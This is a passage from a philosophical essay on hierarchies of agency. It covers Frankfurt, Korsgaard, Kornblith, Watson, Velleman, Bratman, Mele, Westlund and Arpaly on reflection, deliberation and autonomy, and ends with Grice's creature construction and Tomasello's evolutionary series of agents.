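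The willing addict is glad to have his craving. According to T. M. Scanlon, he acts freely and is morally responsible for taking the drug, but he lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. He would take the drug even if he turned against it. On Frankfurt's account, quoted on a page from Pomona College, a person exercises freedom of the will in *securing* the match between her will and her second-order volitions. The willing addict has this match but did not secure it, so a person can approve of a motive without controlling it.

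The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether Frankfurt meant to replace the standard theory of action or to extend it. The example of the addicts fits an extension better, because each man's desire for the drug and belief about how to get it explain his taking it, as the standard theory describes. The men differ only in their attitudes to the desire. This raises a question about autonomy: why should a second-order attitude count as the agent's own view when it is just one more desire?

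### Korsgaard on reflective distance

Frankfurt thinks a wanton could reason perfectly well, but Christine Korsgaard thinks no self-conscious agent could be a wanton. She says that an animal attends to the world, and that its desires serve as its will. Human beings can also attend to their desires, which gives them some distance from them. They must then ask whether a desire is really a reason to act, a problem no other animal has.

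One of Korsgaard's examples is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later will, which leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could easily suppress it, but she knows she would disapprove of herself if she did. She has read David Hume, who thought that we disapprove of unjust acts because they generally undermine the system of justice. Suppressing this will would undermine nothing and would do some good. So she asks whether her disapproval is a reason not to suppress it, and concludes that it isn't.

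The lawyer examines a feeling that was about to stop her, asking where it comes from and whether it should influence her. This differs from ordinary deliberation, in which she would weigh the needs of medical research against the nephew's rights. Korsgaard adds that this questioning has no obvious stopping point. Once the lawyer has set aside her disapproval, she is inclined to do whatever is useful, and she can also ask whether that inclination is a reason to act.

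From this picture Korsgaard reaches a strong conclusion about human action in general. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious agent can turn her attention to a desire and step back from it.
2. When she does so, the desire no longer settles by itself what she will do, and she has to ask whether to act on it.
3. She can answer only by deciding whether the desire is a reason to act.
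4. Deciding that it is a reason means endorsing it.
5. So a self-conscious agent must endorse a desire before she can act on it.

The argument's premises describe an agent who is stepping back from her desires, but its conclusion also covers times when she is not. A person can be able to question a desire without questioning it, and most people act on most of their desires without doing so. Korsgaard sometimes limits her claim to times when the agent is reflecting. To cover other times, she argues that a human being who follows a momentary desire must be treating it as a reason, and so is committed to the principle that momentary desires are reasons. She counts this commitment as a second-order volition.

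People who could have questioned a desire but didn't may not have endorsed it. Similarly, an editor who has the power to read every article before publication has not approved the ones he never opened. We may hold him responsible for those articles, and hold people answerable for desires they could have questioned, but being answerable for something is different from having endorsed it.

The second premise also needs more than self-awareness. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel writes in response to Korsgaard that awareness of our attitudes does not create the problem by itself, and that what he calls freedom is also involved. A man might watch his anger rise as he would watch a kettle boil, but he has no question to answer unless he thinks he has some say in what he does next.

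### Is reflection any better than what it assesses?

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith criticised a pattern of thought that he found in theories of knowledge, reasoning, freedom and normativity. Philosophers notice that beliefs and desires often just arise in us, and that they may be mistaken or move us without our consent. They then turn to reflection as a remedy, assuming that we are in charge when we reflect. Kornblith thinks that any problem with the original attitudes will recur when we assess them.

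Requiring an agent to assess and approve a desire before it may properly move her raises a problem, because her approval is also an attitude that arose somehow. If the approval is acceptable without assessment, it is hard to see why the desire was not. If the approval needs assessment too, she must approve of her approval, and so on without end, much as she would have to deliberate about deliberating if every action required deliberation.

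Kornblith's other objection is empirical. People assess their attitudes through ordinary psychological processes, which have their own causes and biases, and there is good evidence that these processes are often unreliable. In later work, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he compares some of them to "cognitive yes-men" that raise our confidence in a belief without making it more reliable. The smoker might ask herself whether a cigarette helps before a difficult call. She remembers two calls that went well after one, forgets three that didn't, and becomes more confident that smoking helps without being any better informed.

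The charge of unreliability fits Korsgaard's account of reflection better than Frankfurt's. Beliefs are true or false, so it is clear what a reliable process for assessing them would do. Korsgaard's smoker asks whether her craving is a reason, and her answer, like a belief, may be wrong. But the wish of Frankfurt's unwilling addict to be rid of his craving is a preference, and he need not offer it as a discovery about anything. The regress and the point about causes are stronger objections to Frankfurt's account. The addict's second-order volition has causes, just as his craving does, and he may not have chosen either of them.

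One defence comes from Korsgaard, who anticipated the regress and thinks that reflection ends in a principle the agent regards as expressing who she is, for instance as a friend, a citizen or a member of a profession. Kornblith could reply that attachment to such an identity is also an attitude that arose somehow, so Korsgaard still has to explain why it needs no further approval.

A more modest answer drops the requirement that every desire be assessed. If some desires are acceptable without assessment, no regress starts, and assessing the doubtful ones can still be useful. Evidence that reflection often goes wrong does not rule this out, particularly if people reflect together. For example, a friend who hears the smoker's reasoning may remember the three calls that went badly.

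Tweedt (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, contends that if Kornblith's arguments succeed, they give us reason to think reflection *more* valuable than he allows. This has some merit, because a reader whom Kornblith persuades to trust reflection less has reached that view by reflecting. *Critical Notice of Hilary Kornblith's On Reflection* finds some of his arguments compelling but argues that an ambiguity about what reflection is weakens others. The word can mean either having an attitude about one's attitudes or the activity of examining them, and evidence that people examine themselves badly bears mainly on the activity.

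Kornblith's objections give us reason to doubt that reflection is a reliable test of our motives, but it can still be a distinct capacity in the hierarchy. Even if reflection uses the same processes as the rest of our thinking, an agent cannot direct those processes at her own motives unless she can think about motives.

### Does reflecting make us active?

Talk of stepping back from a desire suggests that the desire stops influencing an agent while she considers it, so that she is more active when she reflects than when she simply acts. In *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency*, Katsafanas (2011) distinguishes three claims that philosophers have relied on without separating them: that choice causes action, that motives do not determine choice, and that reflective deliberation suspends the effects of motives. He thinks the first two are true on some precise readings but rejects the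 third, partly on evidence from psychology. He also argues that reflective agents are active in a special way only if the third claim is true.

Katsafanas's example of a jealous man, which he develops further in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will* (2014), shows how a motive can survive scrutiny. The man notices his jealousy and asks whether he has grounds for it. He recalls that Sarah came home a little late and that she got off the phone rather quickly the night before. Someone who wasn't jealous would hardly have noticed these facts, but jealousy draws the man's attention to them and makes them look like evidence. He concludes that his jealousy is justified. Katsafanas points out that Othello doesn't lack reflection either.

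This is more damaging than the general finding that people assess themselves badly, because the motive being assessed influences the assessment. The man feels that he has gained some distance from his jealousy, and that feeling is part of what misleads him.

A Kantian might answer that suspension was not meant as a causal claim. Korsgaard grants that, from outside, a choice may look like the result of the strongest desire, but she argues that the person choosing cannot see it that way and must regard the decision as hers to make. This reply defends her description of the question the agent faces, but it does not support the idea that someone who reflects is *in fact* more active, since the jealous man also regards the decision as his.

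A better defence accepts that reflection does not suspend our motives, but holds that it can help us manage them over time. A man who knows he is prone to jealousy can wait until morning before saying anything, or ask a friend whether twenty minutes is really late. Katsafanas attributes a similar view to Nietzsche, on which conscious thought gradually redirects our emotions but never suspends them. Katsafanas's own example also depends on some reflection succeeding, because the jealous man later thinks again about what had moved him and sees that his rage was unwarranted.

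### The link with deliberation

In the usual order, reflection comes above deliberation, so reflection should require deliberation, but deliberation should not require reflection.

There are good reasons to think that deliberation does not require reflection. The nurse weighed pay against sleep without examining her motives. Frankfurt wrote that nothing in the idea of a wanton prevents him from deliberating about how to do what he wants. A wanton addict could compare two dealers, one cheaper and one nearer, though that is only a choice of means. He could also weigh the drug against a hot meal that the same money would buy, considering how hungry he is and how long the drug will last. He would do this because he cares what he gets, without having any view about which of his desires should move him to act.

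These people might still have been *able* to reflect. A stronger case would be a deliberator who lacked the concepts that reflection requires. Roessler discusses Matthew Boyle's view that such a thinker is possible in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*. According to Boyle, anyone who makes a judgement is implicitly aware of the belief it expresses, but she can deliberate competently without having the concept of belief, and would then be rational without being reflective.

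Roessler doubts this. He adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre in which you are absorbed in counting your cigarettes, but if someone asks what you are doing, you can say at once that you are counting them. It is natural to think you knew this all along, and you could not have known it without the concepts involved. Roessler suggests that implicit self-awareness is better understood as the *ability* to express such knowledge. He also suggests that someone who has fully mastered judgement will be able to reflect on what she judges, since she is open to questions such as "Why do you believe that?"

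If Roessler is right, a full-fledged deliberator always has some knowledge of her own mind. But she can answer his questions without assessing a motive. When asked why she believes it will rain, she can point to the clouds. The nurse can explain her choice of school by saying that she will sleep better. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* favours an even less demanding view, on which people can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. Such a deliberator need not think about reasons, let alone her own motives.

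The claim that reflection requires deliberation is harder to defend. A smoker who feels the craving return may immediately wish she didn't have it, without weighing any reasons. Frankfurt allowed for this, since he thought a person could form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought. The example counts against the claim that every act of reflection involves deliberation, but it doesn't show that an agent could reflect without being able to deliberate, because the smoker could have deliberated if she had wanted to.

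The small child described earlier, who can keep only one consideration in mind and so cannot yet deliberate, offers a test of the claim about capacities. Suppose she knows what wanting is. She wants to hit her brother, remembers that he cried last time, and wishes she didn't want to. She has a desire about one of her desires, and she has assessed it by a single standard, its effect on him. She could not weigh that effect against any reason for hitting him. Perhaps no real child is like this, since children may learn to weigh things before they learn to talk about wanting. But the description seems coherent, so the capacity to reflect apparently does not require the capacity to deliberate.

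The earlier links were more secure because the lower capacity was an ingredient of the higher one. Acting for a reason involves guiding what one does towards an end, and weighing considerations involves responding to them. Deliberation and reflection are not related in this way. What makes thinking deliberation is mainly its *method*, weighing, whereas what makes it reflection is its *topic*, the agent's own motives. Each topic can go with either method:

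| Topic | Without weighing | By weighing |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | The child pulls her hand back from the hot stove | The nurse chooses between two jobs |
| One's own motives | The smoker recoils from her craving | The smoker considers what can be said for and against giving in to such cravings |

A stronger definition of reflection would restore the order. Reflection could mean thinking actively to settle whether a motive should move one, by weighing considerations for and against letting it. Anyone who can do this can weigh one course of action against another, since it would be strange if she could weigh whether to give in to anger but not whether to have soup or salad. The ability to weigh also helps to explain what she is doing when she reflects. The order would be strict if someone could deliberate without having a concept of her own attitudes, as Boyle's deliberator does.

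However, the stronger definition excludes the smoker's recoil and the child's wish about her brother, and it includes the unwilling addict only if he can consider the reasons for taking the drug as well as the reasons against. Evidence that a creature rejects one of its own desires would no longer show that it reflects. Under the ordinary definition, reflection and deliberation belong on separate branches above acting for a reason, which makes reflection more probable in the earlier illustrative calculation. Either definition is defensible, but it would be a mistake to use the ordinary one when looking for evidence of reflection and the stronger one when drawing conclusions from that evidence.

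## Autonomous action

When the smoker keeps to her policy and refuses a colleague's cigarette, her action is autonomous in the sense that she governs herself. Biologists use the word differently, usually for a system that produces and maintains itself, as a bacterium does through its metabolism. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without supervision, as in reports of AI systems working autonomously for hours.

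A system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the others. A hospital patient may need a ventilator to stay alive and have nurses watching him day and night, yet decide by his own values whether to risk an operation. An addict alone in his flat has a body that maintains itself and nobody supervising him, but he may take the drug even though doing so goes against everything he cares about. The highest level of the hierarchy is self-government, which the patient has and the addict lacks.

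It is not obvious how a person could fail to govern herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares such a person to a president whose army dictates what he must approve. The army is a separate decision-maker that overpowers the president. But when a craving overpowers a smoker, the craving is her own, so a theory of autonomy must explain why acting on some of her attitudes counts as governing herself and acting on others does not.

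### One more desire

Frankfurt's second-order volitions suggest an explanation. The smoker wants her craving not to move her, and this desire about a desire is her own view. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why that desire should count as her own view. Suppose that she also dislikes her caution, and would like to be someone who sometimes acts on her cravings. She now has two conflicting second-order desires, and she might not care which prevails. She would then be what Frankfurt called a wanton, but about her second-order desires. In Watson's words, adding second-order desires to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A third-order desire could favour one of the two, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

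Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that a person can identify with a desire *decisively*, and that her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson found this unhelpful. If being decisive only means refusing to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment explains the identification, rather than the levels of desire. A person can also commit directly to a course of action, such as giving up smoking, without first forming an attitude to any of her desires.

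### Values

Watson's own answer depends on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no good at all in doing it. More commonly, people see some good in what they want but want it more than they value it. The smoker may admit that a cigarette would be pleasant, think her health much more important, and still reach for the packet.

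Watson defines a person's *valuational system* as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of the considerations that move her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that the considerations behind her judgements also determine her actions. When an addict takes a drug that he values less than staying off it, he acts intentionally but not freely, because his own motivation prevents him from getting what he values most.

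Watson thinks that values have an authority that second-order desires lack, because nobody can coherently disown all her values at once. The smoker can give up her admiration for reckless people, but only because her other values count against it. If she rejected all her values, she would have no point of view left from which to reject anything. Watson also thinks his account fits how people make decisions, since they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to be effective.

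Valuing something is harder to define. Watson holds that a person's values are the ends and principles she would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. This excludes some attitudes that sound like values. For example, a woman brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may be strongly averse to ending her marriage even though she sees no justification for continuing it. Her aversion is not a value in Watson's sense because it comes from her upbringing rather than her own judgement.

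Adrian Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that unless Watson can give reasons for holding these values and ranking them above desires, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. The objection has some force. If nobody can disown all her values, everybody must have some standpoint, but it doesn't follow that every value a person holds represents her standpoint. A value that she took over from a domineering father and has never questioned might not.

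### A motive the agent cannot disown

Velleman thought that people can be alienated even from their values, and he drew a more radical conclusion in a 1992 essay, *What Happens When Someone Acts?* In one example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His remarks grow sharper, and the two quarrel and part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had made him want to end the friendship, and that this desire had prompted his remarks. The desire and a suitable belief caused his behaviour and made sense of it, yet it seems to him that they did so without his taking part. Velleman concluded that the standard theory describes only defective actions and leaves out the agent.

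Velleman looked for a mental state that does what people think of an agent as doing, which is to stand back from competing motives, assess them and add weight to one of them. He wanted to avoid adding a special kind of causation by agents. The state can't be one that the agent could assess and reject, since something else would then be doing the assessing. His candidate is the motive to act in accordance with reasons. An agent can ask whether she should care so much about having reasons, but if she looks for a reason to care less, she is already acting on the motive she is questioning.

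An attitude that is always present may fail to distinguish self-government from its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy makes this point about the desire to govern oneself, and it applies equally to Velleman's motive. If that motive plays a part in everything a rational agent does, it does so even when the unwilling addict takes the drug. Velleman could answer that the addict's motive is present but too weak. However, the addict does have *a* reason for taking the drug, which is relief, so the motive that is too weak must be a motive to act for the *best* reasons. People can lose interest in acting for the best reasons without ceasing to be agents, so they can disown that motive.

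### Policies that connect an agent over time

Bratman agrees that the standard theory doesn't explain self-government, but he doesn't think the explanation needs an attitude that nobody could disown. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from three features of adult humans: they reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting through time and completing long projects. He connects these features through what he calls *self-governing policies*, policies about how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. The smoker's policy of not smoking might rest on a self-governing policy of not counting her craving for a cigarette as a reason to have one.

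These policies have authority because they help make someone a single agent over time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Structures of Agency* traces this idea to John Locke's view that psychological connections make someone the same person from one year to the next. A memory refers to the same person who had the experience, and an intention for September refers to the same person who will carry it out. A desire, however, can last all summer without referring to anyone's past or future self. If policies help make the smoker one continuing agent, *she* is in control when they control her cravings. She can also revise the policies, unlike a motive she cannot disown.

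Policies can settle questions that values leave open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He values both and cannot rank one above the other, so his values don't determine which choice would be self-governed. He can still adopt a policy of giving more weight to his mother's needs. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) considers what happens if the young man decides to stay and then changes his mind, still thinking the two can't be compared. He acts on one of his values each time, so he governs himself at each moment, but he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

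Bratman also distinguishes governing oneself from managing oneself. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the sirens safely. His plan worked, but while they sang he was not governing himself, because the ropes held him. A smoker who gives her cigarettes to a friend and makes him promise not to return them is in a similar position while she begs for them back.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the policies can do everything they are meant to do. Suppose a man has a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. The policy stops him from reasoning, "I want revenge, so I'll do this." It is less clear that it stops him from reasoning, "Revenge is justified, so I'll do this," because that thought is about revenge, not his desire for it. The smoker's policy could fail in the same way. Her policy is to ignore her craving, but the craving may make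 a cigarette look like a well-earned reward, and she has no policy against rewards.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that intentions can be stable without the action being attributable to the agent in the relevant way, and gives the example of an unwilling addict who plans. Such an addict might arrange his supply weeks ahead and keep to the arrangement while wishing he were free of his addiction. Bratman can fairly reply that the addict has plans but no policy of treating his craving as a reason. But the plans also connect the addict's present with his future, so something besides connection over time must explain why a policy represents the agent's standpoint and a plan to buy drugs doesn't.

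As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy points out, people can also govern themselves in giving up their plans, and even in going against the long-term values behind them. The smoker might decide with a clear head, at her daughter's wedding, to drop her policy and enjoy a cigar. This raises another difficulty, because the policy she is dropping can't be what makes her decision self-governed. She may have a more general plan that the cigar fits, such as making the most of family occasions, but it seems doubtful that she must have one.

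### Did the standard theory leave the agent out?

Alfred Mele rejects the search for an attitude that plays the role of the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, he points out that agents deliberate, decide and act, and that desires do none of these things, so a desire can play the agent's role only metaphorically. On his view, the agent is the human being who acts. The man who quarrelled with his friend took part in the quarrel, though in a defective way, without understanding what he was doing. The standard theory was meant to explain intentional action, so its failure to explain autonomy as well is no objection to it.

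Velleman could accept that the metaphor isn't literally true and still ask which psychological states distinguish the quarrel from a deliberate break. That is a good question, but it concerns a special kind of action. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, also opposes looking for an agent among the workings of the mind, but she draws the opposite lesson to Mele's. She thinks that the standard causal theory, as philosophers usually understand it, creates the problem, and that we should reject it and recognise the agent's place in the world.

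The hierarchy needs Mele's distinction between taking part badly and not taking part at all. If only autonomous agents really acted, no agent could act for a reason without being autonomous, so acting for a reason could not be a separate, lower level. The unwilling addict acts for reasons without being autonomous when he finds a dealer, haggles over the price and hides the drug from his family. The entry on autonomy rightly treats it as a mistake to class him with someone with Tourette's syndrome whose outbursts are not even voluntary, as calling him a passive bystander would do.

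### Ann and Beth

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all give structural accounts of autonomy, which explain it by how a person's attitudes fit together. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele tested such accounts with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but values many other things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has brainwashers replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's overnight, without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them without reservation.

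If Ann's long hours express her second-order volitions, values and policies, then Beth's long hours express hers too. Yet many people think that Ann governs herself and that Beth, at least on the first morning, carries out the dean's wishes. Adding higher-order desires doesn't explain the difference. In a similar case in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, someone implants a second-order desire with a microchip, and could as easily implant a matching third-order desire.

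Mele therefore adds a condition about how a person came to have her attitudes. Roughly, an attitude doesn't support a person's autonomy if someone gave it to her by a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and she did not arrange this herself. The condition rules out some histories but doesn't require any particular one. Beth would meet the condition if the dean had persuaded her with arguments, or if she had hired the brainwashers because she was tired of being distracted.

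Frankfurt answered that it doesn't matter how people come to identify with their motives. Nobody chooses the circumstances that form her, and Ann's love of work may go back to parents who praised her only for good marks. It is also hard to say which histories are the bad ones. A small child has few capacities for controlling her mental life, so her parents can shape her values without bypassing many such capacities. Yet some upbringings seem to leave people less able to govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a danger of circularity, since it is tempting to identify the harmful influences as the ones that undermine autonomy.

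A structural theorist can also explain part of the intuition without giving up the structural view. The dean plainly wronged Beth as she was the evening before, because he destroyed commitments that were hers. The theorist can condemn this and still hold that the woman who wakes up governs herself by the values she now has. Someone who accepts Bratman's view can add that nothing connects these values with her earlier plans, which is a reason to doubt her autonomy on the first morning. That reason weakens as she lives by her new values, and after ten years it has nearly gone. Under Mele's condition, the passage of time alone would not weaken the doubt.

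It also matters whether Beth could change her mind. If the brainwashers made her unable to question her new values, a theorist who thinks that autonomy requires responding to one's own reasoning can deny that she is autonomous without mentioning her past. The story is hardest for structural accounts if she can reconsider as freely as Ann can. But then both women have the *capacity* to govern themselves, and the dispute is about whether Beth exercises it when she acts on her new values. That dispute doesn't affect which other capacities autonomy requires.

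### Answering to other people

If an old friend asks Beth why she no longer comes to dinner, her response might reveal more about whether she governs herself than the history of her values does. Some philosophers hold *relational* accounts, in which autonomy depends on a person's relationships with others. The entry on autonomy describes one version, in which self-government requires enough self-respect and self-trust to form one's own point of view, and other people can destroy both.

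Andrea Westlund proposed a different relational condition in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009). She thinks that an autonomous person must be disposed to answer for the commitments that guide her when others challenge them from outside her own point of view. The condition is partly meant to rule out a type of extreme deference. A wife might always do what her husband prefers and, if a friend asks why, be able only to cite his preferences again. She doesn't treat the question as one about her own commitments. Another wife might accept a subordinate role on religious grounds and be ready to discuss and defend it. Westlund allows that the second wife can be autonomous, so her condition doesn't deny people autonomy merely because others disapprove of what they value.

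A hermit can be disposed to answer for himself even though he has nobody to answer to, since he may be quite ready to take a visitor's criticism seriously. People who dislike explaining themselves are no great problem for Westlund either, because not every stranger who asks is entitled to an answer. Inarticulate people are a harder case. A man may care for his disabled brother for thirty years, turn down every opportunity that would take him away, and have nothing to say about it except that he couldn't do otherwise. Westlund would have to find his readiness to answer in something other than his words, perhaps in the way a serious criticism would trouble him.

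### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property, and as they near what they take to be free territory, his conscience tells him that he is helping to rob Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether his companion is white or black. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth. He says the man is white and tricks them into keeping away. Afterwards he feels bad and puts his failure down to weakness.

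Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit for what he does. On her reading, Huck has talked with Jim on the raft, seen him hope and grieve, and come to respond to him as a fellow human being, although he has never put this into words. Huck's only mistake is about what he has reason to do. Jim's humanity is a good reason to protect him, and Huck lies to the men for that reason rather than on a blind impulse.

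If Arpaly is right, an agent can act well, for good reasons, against his own considered judgement. On most structural accounts, though, Huck does not govern himself, because he sides with his conscience but acts against it. A defender of Watson might hesitate to agree, since Huck's belief about property could be like the woman's aversion to divorce, a product of upbringing that only sounds like a value. But Huck, unlike the woman, does not see through his belief. He would defend it in a calm moment, at least until somebody helped him think of an alternative.

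In *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith argue that an account of autonomous action should attend to whether the agent has reason to have his attitudes and act on them, not to which attitudes are his own. On this view Huck could count as autonomous, since he has every reason to care about Jim. But the view makes it hard to describe someone who governs himself badly. A miser who has thought about his life, stands by his greed and organises everything around it seems to be in charge of himself, however poor his reasons are. It is clearer to distinguish acting well from governing oneself, and to say that Huck does only the first on this occasion and the miser only the second.

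Even if Huck acts autonomously, the example shows only that an autonomous action need not have the agent's reflective approval. It does not refute the claim about capacities, because Huck can reflect. He examines his motives at length on the raft and blames himself for them afterwards.

### What self-government requires

Whether someone could govern herself without being able to assess her motives depends on the theory of self-government.

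| What speaks for the agent | Must she be able to weigh considerations? | Must she be able to reflect on her motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order volitions (Frankfurt) | No | Yes |
| Values (Watson) | Yes | Not obviously |
| The motive to act in accordance with reasons (Velleman) | Yes, if she must compare motives | Yes, if she must stand back from them |
| Self-governing policies (Bratman) | Yes | Yes, if the policies are about desires |

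The second row is the surprising one, because an agent can pass Watson's test without being able to think about her own motives. For Watson, a free agent must rank alternatives by their worth and judge what to do, all things considered, which requires the ability to deliberate. But these judgements are about courses of action. Suppose a woman can weigh health against pleasure but has no concept of a desire. She judges that a second helping isn't worth having and leaves it on the plate. Her values and motives agree, so she passes Watson's test.

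There is some reason to deny that she governs herself. If a craving made the food look more valuable than it is, she could not suspect the craving, and so could not oppose it. The entry on autonomy holds that self-government requires a governing point of view and a governed one, and that a creature unable to distance itself from its motives would lack the first. Watson's supporters can reply that the woman has both, since she can judge that something isn't worth doing while an appetite pulls her towards it. The ability to notice and correct for the pull would make her better at governing herself, but on their view she could govern herself without it.

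The claim that autonomy requires reflection is therefore secure only if governing oneself includes taking a stand on one's own motives. It is safer to say that autonomy requires the capacity to act for a reason, because all these theories concern how an agent's reasons and motives lead her to act, and an agent who could do nothing for a reason would have no actions of the relevant kind to govern. An agent can reflect without deliberating, as the child who wished that she didn't want to hit her brother showed, so an autonomous agent needs to deliberate only if her values or policies have to come from weighing reasons.

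### Responsibility

People expect one another to justify what they do. Ferrero observes that a dog chasing someone may have reasons, but that it would be pointless to ask the dog for them and inappropriate to hold it accountable. A person who chases someone owes an explanation, and if she can't give a good one, she ought to stop. We treat her this way because she can consider whether her reasons are good enough and change what she does as a result, two abilities that often figure in accounts of autonomy. It makes sense to criticize an agent with these abilities because criticism can lead her to act differently.

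Responsibility for a particular action is still different from autonomy in doing it. A weak-willed man who stays for another drink, knowing he should go home, is not governing himself very well, but that doesn't excuse him. Othello is overcome by jealousy when he kills Desdemona. The entry on autonomy argues that he would be accountable even if his character had made him unable to respond to the evidence of her innocence. A philosopher who thinks responsibility is incompatible with determinism would disagree if forces beyond Othello's control had fixed that character. And if Arpaly is right, Huck deserves praise for an action he regards as a failure of self-control.

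People can also be autonomous without being open to blame. A doctor may follow her own values when she prescribes a drug whose dangers nobody could have known. Someone else might live by firm policies of her own and yet not be to blame for the harm she does, because she cannot understand the difference between right and wrong.

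## Is there a single ordering? Additive, transformative and many-dimensional views

The five kinds of action don't fall into a single order when we compare them in pairs. Reflection seems to branch off alongside deliberation, and the place of autonomy depends on which theory of autonomy is right. A defender of the single ordering could reply that comparing pairs misses the rationale for the whole series. Perhaps each capacity solves a problem that a creature with only the earlier capacities could not solve.

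### Designing an agent in stages

Paul Grice turned this idea into a method in *Method in Philosophical Psychology* (1974). A set of online notes, *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*, quotes his proposal to imagine a sequence of types of creature, which he called pirots, as models for actual creatures. The philosopher works out a psychological theory for each type and compares it with the concepts we apply to similar real creatures. Where the two don't match, she goes "back to the drawing-board". The aim is to justify the use of a term such as "desire" by showing what kind of creature calls for it, as the imaginary bee that kept flying at unreachable nectar did.

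Bratman, in *Rational Planning Agency*, traces this strategy of creature construction to Grice and refers to his own essay "Valuing and the Will" (2000), which builds up to an agent that values things and governs itself. In outline, his sequence runs as follows, with an imaginary forager to supply the details:

1. The forager begins with beliefs and desires, and acts on whichever desire is strongest at the time. The smell of some berries makes it eat them, although they made it ill last week. It needs desires that respond to what it knows about satisfying them.
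2. It now wants more sensible things, but it still chooses from moment to moment. There are salmon in a river two days away, and it can't get there without gathering food for the journey and agreeing with a companion when to leave. It needs plans.
3. On the way it passes a tree full of honey, and for an hour honey seems better than salmon. It needs a tendency to keep to a plan when it expects to regret giving it up.
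4. Its anger at a rival keeps spoiling its hunting. It would do better if it could oppose the anger itself, so it needs desires about its desires.
5. These desires can also conflict, and can change from one day to the next. It needs settled policies about which of its desires to treat as reasons.

The construction offers a possible account of how self-government could develop from belief and desire without adding anything mysterious. It also assigns each capacity a function, which is part of what an explanation of the series should do.

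It doesn't show that this is the only route. Suppose only two requirements are firm. The forager must have plans before it can keep to them under temptation, and it must have both plans and desires about its desires before it can have policies about its desires. Of the 120 possible orders for the five additions, 25 meet both requirements. In some of these, the forager comes to dislike its own anger before it can plan.

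A problem can also have more than one solution. The designer could deal with the honey by making the forager indifferent to sweetness, or by giving it a companion that drags it away from the tree. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman, illustrates this kind of choice with a customer called Dee, who wants human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets and play together nicely when they are free. One firm, named after Bratman, offers to build them from individual planning agents without adding anything "fundamentally discontinuous". Its competitor is named after Margaret Gilbert, who holds that acting together involves a joint commitment that can't be reduced to individual intentions. If both firms' creatures could carry the table up the steps, Dee couldn't tell from that alone which design she had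 bought.

Creature construction therefore shows that capacities can be designed in a particular order. To show that one capacity presupposes another, a philosopher must also rule out every coherent design that has the higher capacity without the lower one.

### An order in evolution

Natural selection has also produced agents by modifying earlier ones, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello reconstructs a series of them in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He uses living animals as models for extinct ancestors and distinguishes four types of agent:

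| Type of agent | Living model | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | It pursues goals flexibly and can hold back an action |
| Intentional | Squirrels and other mammals | It compares possible actions and their likely results before it acts |
| Rational | Great apes | It understands something of why things happen, and monitors its own decisions |
| Socially normative | Human beings | It forms goals jointly with others and regulates itself by shared standards |

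Tomasello links each change to a new kind of unpredictability. For example, early mammals lived in groups and competed with one another for food, so an animal that could compare several courses of action had an advantage. Early humans came to depend on finding food together, so they had to choose good partners and be good partners themselves. This is rather like creature construction, except that the problems come from the environment.

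His series only partly matches the five kinds of action. His goal-directed agents show purposive behaviour, but he sets the threshold higher than many philosophers do. He classes very simple animals such as tiny roundworms as merely animate, whereas Burge counted even a paramecium as a primitive agent. An intentional agent that compares results does something like deliberating, although it need not weigh considerations as reasons for or against anything. A rational agent that monitors its decisions does something like reflecting, but noticing that one is unsure which cup hides the food is different from asking whether one should act out of greed.

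His series diverges most at the top. Socially normative agents regulate themselves by standards they share with others, which resembles the answerability in relational accounts of autonomy. But a person can follow her group's standards without making them her own, and the smoker's policy of not smoking need not involve anyone else's standards. Tomasello's last step is therefore a different capacity from self-government, even if the same species has both.

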